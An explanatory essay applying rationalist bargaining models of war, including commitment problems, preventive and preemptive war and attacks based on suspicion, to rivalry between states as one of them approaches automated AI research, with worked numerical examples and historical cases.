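# Preventive war and the commitment problem when a state nears automated AI research

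## Why rational states fight, and what automated AI research could change

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop an expected shift in power. Political scientists often trace such wars to a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but don't make one because one side will later have the incentive and the ability to break it. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to keep behaving as if it were weak, but its neighbours have little reason to believe it.

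Scholars developed this theory with armies, territory and alliances in mind. It may also apply to AI research, because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, and the first country to automate that work might quickly gain a lot of power. Here, "leading state" means that country (the "rising state" in the war literature), and "rival" means the country that expects to lose ground (the "declining state"). In most discussions, the two are the United States and China.

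### Why fight at all?

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war between them would end would both do better to agree on something close to that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), argues that the standard theories mostly fail to explain why states fight anyway. The absence of a world government explains why nothing stops a state from attacking, but not why it would choose war when a treaty could give it the same thing. The belief that a war's gains would exceed its losses fails for the same reason, since a deal with the same result would avoid the losses. Even a state's expectation that it will decline is not enough. Its rising rival does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions, now and later, that make attacking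 a bad idea.

Fearon deliberately left out two simpler explanations for war: leaders can be irrational, and they can enjoy a war's gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon thinks the second matters a great deal in practice, but asks instead why states that act as single, rational agents fight. Treating a state as a single agent is a bigger simplification than usual for AI, because much of the research happens in private companies whose interests may differ from their government's.

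### One round of bargaining

Suppose the two states are arguing over something worth 1 in total. It could be territory, trade terms or influence over third countries. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. The leading state wins with probability p = 0.4, and the war destroys a share d = 0.2 of the stakes whoever wins. On average, fighting is then worth

- p(1 − d) = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the leading state
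- (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the rival

These add up to 0.80. War would destroy the missing 0.20, which the two sides can share if they don't fight. The leading state prefers any division that gives it more than 0.32 to war. The rival prefers any division that gives it more than 0.48 to war, which leaves the leading state less than 0.52. Settlements that give the leading state between 0.32 and 0.52 are therefore the bargaining range, the peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon wrote the cost of war as a separate amount for each side, so the range runs from p minus one state's cost to p plus the other's. Costs of 0.08 and 0.12 produce the numbers above.

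The width of the range is always d, and changing p only shifts it. At p = 0.9 the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92, which is a bad deal for the rival but still better than fighting. So a lopsided balance of power does not cause war in this model. More destructive wars leave more room for a deal. If a nuclear exchange destroyed 90% of the stakes, both sides would prefer any division that gives the leading state between 0.04 and 0.94. A cyberattack on a data centre destroys little, so the range of deals that both sides prefer to it is narrow.

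The result depends on three assumptions. The states must understand that there is one true p, even if they disagree about what it is. They must not enjoy gambling with their own survival. And the thing in dispute must be divisible, which looks like the weakest assumption for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and if that were literally true, there would be nothing to split. Fearon replies to claims of this kind that states can usually compensate each other with something else, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. With AI, governments could divide chips, market access and revenue.

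### How bargains fail

Fearon found two convincing explanations for why rational states might miss deals better than war: private information that states have a motive to misrepresent, and commitment problems.

Private information can eliminate the range of settlements that both states prefer to war. If d = 0.2 and the leading state puts its chance of winning at 0.7 while the rival puts its own at 0.6, fighting looks worth 0.56 to the leading state and 0.48 to the rival. These values add up to 1.04, which is more than there is to divide. At this value of d, the range disappears once the two estimates sum to more than 1.25.

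Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. (If "almost certain" means 0.9, the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.4.) Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but it had no good way to make Russia less confident. The Russians would not have believed announcements about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

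Commitment problems can cause war without any such disagreement. Both sides can know everything about each other, agree on p, agree that a deal would be better than war, and still fight, because no authority can make either side keep its word. Preemptive and preventive wars both start this way.

### Preemptive and preventive war

A state starts a preemptive war because it thinks the other side is about to attack and that striking first gives an advantage. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to.

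Let f be the first-strike advantage, the gap between a state's chance of winning when it attacks first and its chance when the other side does. Suppose the leading state wins with probability 0.5 if it strikes first and 0.3 if the rival does, so f = 0.2. The leading state now needs at least 0.40 from peace to prefer it to attacking first, and the rival needs at least 0.56. The bargaining range shrinks to between 0.40 and 0.44 for the leading state, and it disappears if f rises above 0.25.

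Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone cause wars. Even European leaders in July 1914, who believed these advantages were large, did not reason that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. It seems more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range until some other problem, such as private information, is enough to cause war.

In a preventive war, the rival fights now because its position will get worse, even if it faces no imminent attack. Suppose p will rise from 0.4 to 0.8. Today the leading state can demand at most 0.52 without provoking a war. After the shift, fighting will be worth only 0.16 to the rival, so the leading state will be able to demand up to 0.84. It would gladly promise today to demand less later, since that might prevent an attack, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. Robert Powell, another political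 scientist, later gave a general condition under which such a shift is too large for any peaceful bargain to survive.

The rival may attack because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other state has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power. An AI lead could also give a state bargaining power, through trade and technology as much as through weapons.

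The two dangers also call for different remedies. Hardening missile silos reduces f, and so reduces the temptation to strike first in a crisis. It does much less to reassure a rival worried about what p will be in three years. Fearon thought preventive motives were the more common and important of the two in practice, and cited the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

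### Automated research and the intelligence explosion

Automated AI research means AI systems doing most or all of the work of designing, training and testing better AI systems. If the new systems are also better at that work, each generation can speed up the making of the next, and the rapid progress that results is called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues note that this feedback loop could include hardware as well as software, with AI systems improving both chips and the capacity to manufacture them. Whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and how fast, is disputed.

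Strategists worry most about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. In the bargaining model, this means p rises close to 1 and stays there. Fighting is then worth almost nothing to the rival, so the leading state can offer it almost nothing. The rise from 0.4 to 0.8 in the example above falls well short of this, but it already puts most of the stakes within one side's reach.

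### How far automation has come

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Lines of code are a crude measure, as the company admits, and people still chose most of the goals. In September the company proposed a better measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. Claude ran none of the measured work fully autonomously. The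 26% is itself a Claude model's estimate. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and one Claude model examined how staff carried them out while another graded the degree of automation.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other laboratories' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The gain comes mainly from AI that helps human researchers. According to a summary by Globaia, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its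 own to the most important parts of model training.

By the definition above, AI research at Anthropic is not yet automated, since 26% is short of "most". But the share rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months.

### Power that grows inside a data centre

A state's neighbours can see it build warships or move divisions to a border. AI research happens indoors, and even outsiders invited to assess it have trouble measuring it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. Japan faced much the same difficulty in 1904, because Russia could have used the same facts that might have convinced it.

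Observers also disagree about which milestones the company has passed. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the fastest earlier pace with AI as the plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the public version of the report that Anthropic seems to have crossed that threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. A foreign government would have to rely on the same public version unless its spies obtained the rest.

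Better information would not remove the commitment problem, though. A rival that could see everything would know for certain that the leading state was about to gain power through research inside its own data centres, and that no promise made today would bind the government that later held that power. The central question is what happens between two states in that position.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either superpower would start a war over AI: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the other side's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They still think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. This is a problem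 for any agreement whose obligations begin at an AI research milestone. Such an agreement needs a public sign that the leading state has reached the milestone, and the rival could take that sign as evidence that its time to act is running out.

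## How an expected shift in power rules out a peaceful bargain

A leading state that can't credibly promise concessions later could make them now. Before its chance of winning a war rises from 0.4 to 0.8, it could give the rival nearly everything in dispute, and the rival would enjoy those gains until the balance of power shifted. Sometimes that is enough to keep the peace. But Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that if the shift is large and fast enough, the rival does better by fighting even if the leading state gives up everything today.

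### What each side can get by fighting

This argument requires stakes that yield a benefit every year, as trade or influence does, rather than a single prize. We can set each year's benefit to 1. States care somewhat less about later years, so next year's benefit is worth δ today, the following year's is worth δ², and so on. The whole stream is then worth B = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9 a year.

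Either side can start a war. The winner takes the whole stream for good, minus the share d that the war destroys every year. So in year t the two sides can secure

- M1(t) = p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) for the leading state
- M2(t) = (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) for the rival

This illustration uses p = 0.4 and d = 0.2 from the one-round example, and none of the numbers is an estimate of anything real. The leading state can secure 3.2 by fighting and the rival 4.8, so they would save 2 of the original 10 by not fighting. Dividing the two states' totals by 10 gives the same yearly averages as before, 0.32 and 0.48.

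### The best offer the leading state can make

The rival will turn down any offer worth less than 4.8. This year the leading state can give up the entire payout, which is 1. It can't credibly offer the entire payout in later years, because from next year it could fight and secure M1(t + 1), and it would never settle for less than that. The most the rival can count on from next year onwards is therefore B − M1(t + 1), and waiting a year reduces the value of that by a factor of δ. The best credible offer is

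1 + δ[B − M1(t + 1)]

and bargaining fails if M2(t) is larger. This year's payout plus the discounted value of all the later ones is the whole stream, so 1 + δB is just B. Using that, and subtracting M1(t) from both sides, gives Powell's condition:

δM1(t + 1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

If the leading state's position improves from one year to the next by more than the two states save by not fighting, there is no peaceful offer that the rival will both believe and accept.

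Suppose p rises by Δ = 0.4 within a year, to 0.8. From next year the leading state can secure 6.4 by fighting, which leaves 3.6 for the rival. The most it can credibly offer the rival today is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24, an average of 0.424 a year. Fighting now is worth 0.48 a year to the rival, so the rival fights. The condition for war is met because the leading state's position would improve by 2.56, which is more than the 2 that war would destroy.

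Both sides would prefer many deals to this war. Splitting every year's payout equally, forever, would be worth 5 to each. But next year the leading state could get 6.4 by fighting, so it would abandon a deal that gave it 5, and the rival knows this today.

Powell shows that drawing lots for an indivisible prize can fail for the same reason. With the same odds as a war, the draw would be worth 0.4 to the leading state and 0.6 to the rival, more than either would get from fighting. But the loser would have to accept the result, and a government that lost a draw for AI dominance would have to shut down its own programme and let the winner pull ahead.

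The offer of 4.24 is also optimistic, because it assumes that the leading state, once strong, will take only what it could get by fighting and leave the rival all the savings from peace. The rival then gets 0.36 a year. If the leading state keeps those savings for itself, the rival gets only 0.16, as in the one-round example. So when the condition holds, war is better for the rival than even the best peace it could hope for.

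Fearon pointed out that the rival also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power wouldn't fall and it would have no need to attack now. But a war next year would be worth very little to it, so it would give in, and both states know this.

Something like this happened in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise not to, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, since Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia was stronger. He does not think Germany's fear caused the war by itself. The German government seems to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on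 Serbia, and the preventive motive mostly made Germany more willing to risk a Russian refusal.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence. The essay argues that private information and, especially, commitment problems create a significant risk of "pre-emptive" war. Under the definitions used here, most of that risk would be of preventive war.

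### Patient states

Putting the formulas for fighting into the condition, and multiplying through by 1 − δ, gives

(1 − d)[δΔ − (1 − δ)p] > d

If the states are patient, δ is close to 1, and a year of concessions hardly matters next to all the years that follow. The condition then reduces to

Δ(1 − d) > d

Fighting now instead of later raises the rival's chance of winning by Δ, and the winner gets the share 1 − d that survives the war. Patient states fight if the gain from fighting now, Δ(1 − d), is greater than the damage, d. At d = 0.2, they fight if Δ is above 0.25. This threshold doesn't depend on the starting value of p, so a shift from 0.1 to 0.4 is as dangerous as a shift from 0.6 to 0.9.

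Fearon's original condition was different. If p1 and p2 are the leading state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and cB is the rival's cost of war, the rival attacks when

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

In this model, war does its damage once, and the squared term makes that damage negligible as δ approaches 1. Very patient states would then fight over almost any shift in power. In Powell's model, the damage recurs every year, so it stays significant however patient the states are.

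The better version depends on the kind of attack. A nuclear war would do damage for generations, but wrecking a data centre would be closer to a one-time loss. The threshold of 0.25 may therefore understate the risk of limited attacks.

### Slow shifts can cause war too

If the shift takes longer, the leading state has more years in which to compensate the rival before it becomes strong. Suppose p still rises from 0.4 to 0.8, but in equal yearly steps. The leading state gives the rival everything until the rise is complete, and 0.36 a year after that. This is what the rival gets on average, compared with 0.48 from fighting at the start:

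| Time the rise takes | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.424 | 0.366 |
| 2 years | 0.482 | 0.373 |
| 4 years | 0.580 | 0.385 |

At δ = 0.9, stretching the rise over two years is barely enough to make a deal possible. If the leading state later bargains hard and leaves the rival only 0.16 a year, the rival's average over the two-year rise and the years after it falls to 0.32, and the rival fights.

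At δ = 0.99, even a four-year rise is too fast, because the rival cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Owning everything for four years would not make up for being weak forever after. In this example, the rise would have to take 21 years before the rival preferred peace.

The four-year case also shows that Powell's condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. The condition compares only one year with the next, and p rises by just 0.1 each year. On a yearly average, the leading state's position improves by less than 0.08 at each step, while peace saves 0.2, so the condition isn't met in any year. The rival fights anyway because it considers the whole rise in p.

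Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analysed shifts that last for any number of periods and found a broader condition that guarantees war. Under this condition, even relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist. This result brings the bargaining models closer to power transition theory, an older school that studies the long-term rise and decline of great powers. For extremely patient states, only the total rise matters, not its speed. In the example, this gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, well above the 0.2 that war destroys.

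Krainin also found that a shift may cause war only after a delay. Suppose p will stay at 0.4 for three years and then jump to 0.8. The rival's odds are as good in the third year as in the first, so it can enjoy its share of the benefits of peace until just before the jump, then attack. Everyone might know about the shift for years before war breaks out, and early calm would be no evidence that the danger had passed.

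AI could also make the opposite problem worse. If an intelligence explosion raised p from 0.4 to 0.8 in one month, the rival would get only a month of concessions. Even with an annual δ of 0.9, the best credible offer would then average 0.366, about the same as a far more patient rival would get if the rise took a year.

The theory is hard to test because it depends on what the rival's leaders expect. Historians can measure the power states had more easily than the power their neighbours expected them to have. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* identifies this as the main difficulty for statistical studies, so it models leaders' expectations directly. The calculations above also assume that the rival is sure the shift is coming.

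### Cheap attacks and ruinous wars

For patient states, the condition is the same as Δ > d/(1 − d), so the smallest shift that causes war depends only on how destructive the war would be.

| Share of the stakes destroyed | Rise in p needed for war |
|---|---|
| 1% | just over 0.01 |
| 5% | about 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | more than 1, which is impossible |

If the leading state's chance of winning a war starts at p = 0.4, it can rise by at most 0.6. In this model, a rational rival would then never start a war that destroys more than 37.5% of the stakes. It would not start a nuclear exchange that destroyed 90% of them, even if the shift in power would give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage.

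But governments can risk nuclear war without deliberately starting one. Suppose an attack destroys 1% of the stakes if it stays limited, and has a 10% chance of escalating into an exchange that destroys 90%. The expected damage is 9.9%, so the rival attacks if it expects p to rise by more than about 0.11 (assuming its odds of winning are the same whether or not the attack escalates). The chance of escalation makes the required shift roughly ten times as large, but that is still much smaller than the shift in the running example.

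The top of the table applies poorly to sabotage. In the model, a war settles the contest permanently, but the leading state can rebuild a destroyed data centre.

In the running example, the rival loses 0.32 of each year's payout by being weak. Winning a war would prevent that loss permanently, while sabotage that delays the leading state by a year would prevent it for only that year. The rival should therefore compare 0.32 of a single year's payout with what it would lose by carrying out the sabotage, including losses from any retaliation, and it would face the same decision the next year. Sabotage could still be worth repeating if those losses were small, and a delay would be worth more if the rival used it to catch up.

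Powell also describes how an endless arms burden can lead to war without any shift in power. If the two sides together spend more each year on deterring each other than a war would destroy, at least one of them prefers to attack, because winning would let it stop paying for deterrence. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, writing that the indefinite cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. At d = 0.2, the two sides would have to spend more than a fifth of everything at stake each year. An AI race that lasted decades without a winner might conceivably reach that level, but a fast shift in power is the more immediate worry.

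### Striking first is also a shift in power

Powell shows that first-strike advantages work through the same mechanism, even though they exist when neither side is growing stronger. A state that decides to negotiate gives up its own chance to strike first and hands that chance to the other side, so the decision itself shifts power against it.

In Powell's notation the leading state wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if the rival does. The whole gap is 2f. (The gunslinger example above used f for the whole gap, so its f = 0.2 is 0.1 here.) For patient states, bargaining fails if

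2f(1 − d) > d

This is the preventive-war condition with the first-strike gap in place of Δ, so both thresholds are 0.25 at d = 0.2.

The two dangers also add up. A rival that holds back this year gives up its first strike, and next year it faces a leading state that is stronger by Δ and can strike first itself. Putting both changes into the general condition gives

(Δ + 2f)(1 − d) > d

Suppose the expected rise and the first-strike gap are each 0.15. Neither alone is enough for war at d = 0.2, but their sum is, because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2. This fits Fearon's view that first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse. It also means that protecting data centres and missile silos against surprise attack helps prevent war even if the rival's main worry is the long-term shift.

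Some advantages for attackers do not create a commitment problem. Fearon found that if the only advantage is that attacking takes fewer resources than defending, the range of stable deals narrows but no new commitment problem appears. A technology that makes total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, may make both sides more cautious. A cyber weapon that takes few resources to use is therefore less destabilising than one that works only if its owner uses it first.

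### Bargaining over the sources of power

So far we have assumed that p rises on its own, but the leading state has some control over it. Computing power earns money and also trains the next generation of AI systems, so a government that gives up chips today will be weaker in future negotiations. A research pause is a similar concession. The two states could therefore strike a different kind of bargain, in which the leading state gives up some of its future strength instead of promising not to use it.

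States can be afraid to make concessions like these. In 1939 Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Their refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Fearon gives this as a possible example of the commitment problem.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that states can avoid war even when what they bargain over affects their future power. In the model, two states bargain over territory in repeated rounds, and the territory each holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next round. If that chance changes smoothly with territory, they never fight. One side makes a series of concessions, each too small to be worth a war. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, that side takes ten rounds to concede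 what it would give up in one if territory had no effect on power.

Even without a war, the weaker state can lose nearly everything through a series of small concessions. This can happen when a little extra territory greatly improves a state's chance of winning a war. When territory matters less, the two states move towards a rough balance. AI may well resemble the first case, because a state with more computing power can use it for research that makes its computing power more useful. A rival might then become irrelevant through small concessions without ever having a good moment to fight.

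War becomes possible again if power jumps at some threshold, such as a river or mountain range in Fearon's examples. A state that gives up the last strip of land on its own side of a river may lose the ability to defend the rest. The other side would like to promise to stop there, but it can't do so credibly because the new position would be too useful for taking more. The first state therefore fights rather than concede even that strip.

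In Fearon's model, a jump in power of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough. Powell argues that this is partly because the model treats war as a one-off cost. If war does permanent damage, the size required depends on who has the bargaining power. A jump of any size can still cause war if the state demanding the concession also dictates the terms. If the state making the concession dictates them, it keeps the savings from peace, so the jump has to exceed d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 in the running example.

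Powell thinks a jump of that size is less plausible for ordinary geography, but it might be more plausible for automated AI research. If a certain amount of computing power is enough to automate the research and slightly less is not, then most transfers of chips would shift power only a little, while one small transfer would shift it a great deal. Chips are easy to count and divide, but that wouldn't help two governments agree on who gets the batch that would let one of them automate the research.

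### Could the leading state simply agree to rise less?

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, goes further and argues that shifts in power never cause war if states can bargain over what makes them powerful. In Chadefaux's main model, an offer divides both the territory and the military resources that will decide any war in the next period. When states can bargain over both, every equilibrium is peaceful, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. The declining state doesn't have to trust the rising state's promise, because the deal leaves the rising state too weak to gain from breaking it.

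In the running example, the leading state could avoid an attack by giving up a fifth of its expected rise in power. With δ = 0.9 and a one-year rise, it would limit the increase in p to 0.32 instead of 0.4. The best credible offer would then average 0.482 a year, slightly more than the rival gets from war. The leading state would average about 0.52, compared with 0.32 from fighting now, and would still end up much stronger than it began.

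States do make bargains of this kind. After the First World War, the United States could afford to overtake the Royal Navy and had announced plans for a navy "second to none". Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it agreed to limits and scrapped ships, including unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, created in 1951, put French and German production of two essential war materials under a common authority that could monitor companies and impose fines. The authority could give early warning if either country began to cheat, though it had no army, and it let the German economy grow.

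Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the record shows, because states often decide not to start a build-up that would alarm their neighbours. That is plausible but hard to check. It is also unclear how close Britain and the United States were to war in 1922, although Chadefaux cites officials of the time who took the possibility seriously.

Bargaining over the sources of power might not work for AI, partly because some of them can't be handed over. A state can't unlearn how to train a model, for example. Chadefaux responds that knowledge usually has to be combined with something material, so a state can compensate by giving up more of the material part, which for AI would mean chips. This response is weaker if better algorithms let a state do the same research with far fewer chips.

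Other sources of power are hard to divide. Chadefaux gives the example of a country's first nuclear weapon, which is hard to give up in part. Automated AI research could create the same difficulty if most of the gain comes only at the end. The leading state would then have to choose between a concession that barely affects its rise and one that gives up most of it.

A state may also reject a concession because it would lose other benefits. Limits on computing power could hold back medicine, business and entertainment as well as the building of stronger AI systems. Chadefaux notes that China might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and an American government might likewise refuse to slow its AI industry.

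If the same thing makes a state both rich and strong, war can return when the two sides differ in patience. The danger arises when an impatient leading state faces a patient rival. The leading state won't give up much now for a better future, and the rival cares too much about that future to accept a small concession. Chadefaux suggests that autocracies may be more patient than democracies, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the worst pairing. The United States and China would fit that pairing if the United States leads and China falls behind. But nobody can observe a government's discount rate, and Chadefaux warns against inferring it from regime type.

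A research pause is also weaker if it can be reversed quickly. The best offer the leading state can make depends on M1(t + 1), what it could secure by fighting next year. Scrapping battleships lowered M1(t + 1) because a replacement fleet takes years to build. If a government can end a pause within weeks and quickly regain the lost ground, M1(t + 1) is almost as high as it would have been without the pause, and the rival has almost as much reason to attack.

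## When the shift is hidden: attacks based on suspicion

A government that expects to be attacked for automating AI research can decide that the extra power isn't worth it. Debs and Monteiro (2014) object to the standard theory on these grounds in *Known Unknowns*. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make, and that the threat of war can deter those investments.

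### Why visible projects don't cause wars

Suppose a project will take three years to produce results, and the rival can see it from the first day. The rival threatens to attack unless the work stops. If Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, the threat is credible, because the rival would do better by fighting now than by letting the shift happen. The leading state would pay for the project and get a war instead of the extra power, so it doesn't start the project. If Δ(1 − d) is less than d, the threat is not credible, so the leading state goes ahead and the rival accepts somewhat worse terms. Neither case leads to war, however large the potential shift.

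Kocher concludes in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that the classic commitment problem never causes war when power comes from fully observable investments that take time to pay off. In Kocher's example, China would need decades to build a navy able to operate worldwide, and everyone could watch, so the United States would be well placed to deter the attempt.

AI research fits this argument less well. Building a data centre takes years, but going from partly to fully automated research inside it might take only months, so a rival's threat might come too late. AI research also earns money, unlike a secret weapons programme, so the rival has to threaten something worse than losing that revenue.

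### A game with hidden projects

War becomes possible again when the rival can't be sure whether a project exists. A simplified version of Debs and Monteiro's game has four steps:

1. The leading state decides whether to start a project, which costs k and will raise its chance of winning a war by Δ.
2. If it starts one, the rival finds proof with probability s. If it doesn't, there is nothing to find.
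3. The rival attacks or waits.
4. If the rival waits, any project pays off and the leading state gets better terms.

With proof, the rival attacks whenever Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. Without proof, it has to act on its belief q that the project exists. Waiting avoids the damage d that war would do, but if there is a project, waiting also costs the rival Δ(1 − d). (This assumes patient states, and that the rival keeps the savings from peace.) The rival therefore attacks when

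qΔ(1 − d) > d

If d = 0.2 and Δ = 0.5, the rival stands to lose 0.4 of each year's payout, and it attacks if q exceeds 0.5. At q = 1, the condition for attacking is the same as for a shift that everyone knows is coming.

The belief needed for an attack depends heavily on how destructive the attack would be. At Δ = 0.5:

| Share of the stakes destroyed | Belief needed for an attack |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
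| 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 86% |
| more than 33% | no belief is enough |

So a rival that would lose little by attacking would do so on very little evidence. The top row exaggerates this, because such attacks rarely prevent the shift in power permanently. The formula also treats this year as the rival's last chance to attack, but a rival that could gather more evidence and still attack next year would often do better to wait.

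### Why better technology means more mistakes

If the rival never attacked without proof, the leading state would be tempted to start a project and hope it went undetected. If the leading state always started one, the rival would always attack, which would make starting a project pointless. But if the leading state never started one, the rival would have no reason to attack. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable, with the leading state sometimes starting a project and the rival sometimes attacking without proof.

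In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own plan, both of them gamble. The leading state starts a project just often enough that a rival without proof is exactly at its belief threshold. The rival attacks just often enough that a project is barely worth its cost. With d = 0.2, and with made-up values of k = 0.04 a year and s = 0.5, this gives:

| Rise in p (Δ) | Chance of a project | Chance of attack without proof | Share of those attacks that are mistaken |
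|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 77% | 75% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 59% | 83% | 58% |

The exact percentages don't mean much, but each column moves in the same direction for other values. A more powerful technology makes the rival willing to attack on weaker suspicion. Fear of attack then makes the leading state less likely to start a project, so a larger share of attacks hit a state that had no project. Less destructive wars have the same effect.

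Imperfect detection can keep the peace. In the example with Δ = 0.5, the leading state gives up on secret projects once the rival has more than a 90% chance of finding proof, because the expected gain no longer covers the cost. If the project cost a tenth as much, the rival would need a 99% chance. If the research paid for itself, the risk of discovery alone would not deter the leading state.

### Iraq in 2003

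Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, treat the American invasion of Iraq as a preventive war based on suspicion. The United States was the rival in this case, although it was far stronger than Iraq, because an Iraqi nuclear weapon would have left it unable to overthrow Saddam Hussein. After the easy victory of 1991, American officials expected few losses in a war against a non-nuclear Iraq.

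They attribute the timing to the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which the Bush administration lost confidence that its intelligence agencies would spot threats early enough. It adopted what became known as the one percent doctrine, attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which treated unlikely but very dangerous events as certain. Saddam let UN inspectors back in after September 2002, but their results were ambiguous, and it became clear only after the invasion that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. By the formula above, a 1% belief would justify an attack at Δ = 0.5 only if the war destroyed less than about 0.5% of the stakes.

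North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but the United States did not invade. Debs and Monteiro explain this by arguing that d was high, because North Korea could do enormous damage with conventional weapons, and that Δ was low, because the United States had few military options against North Korea even before it had the bomb.

David Lake, another political scientist, disagreed in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva. He thinks nearly everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing these weapons, so there was little uncertainty for the model to explain. Lake asks why officials were so sure, and why Saddam kept up the ambiguity when war was almost certain. On the second question, he argues that Saddam also wanted to deter Iran and potential rebels at home. Debs and Monteiro reply that Saddam had been addressing those audiences for more than a decade, so deterring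 them can't explain why war came in 2003.

Lake also points out that the administration left the cost of governing Iraq out of its estimates. This seems like the more serious problem for a rationalist account. We can use the threshold to predict what a government will do given its estimates of q and d, but the administration got both badly wrong in Iraq, and both errors made war look better.

Iraq's hostility to the United States was hardly in doubt. When a declining state is unsure whether its goals conflict with the rising state's, it may have a better option than war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that responds with limited containment instead. The rising state then gains less by faking friendliness, so real cooperation becomes more believable, and the declining state can avoid preventive war even when the shift in power is large. This result is less reassuring for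 AI because the United States and China already see each other as competitors.

### What outsiders can see of AI research

Large data centres are hard to hide. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses about as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellite searches are reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are harder to spot because at about 1 megawatt the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at about 0.1 megawatts the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

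According to the same paper, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the others, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried hard might hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

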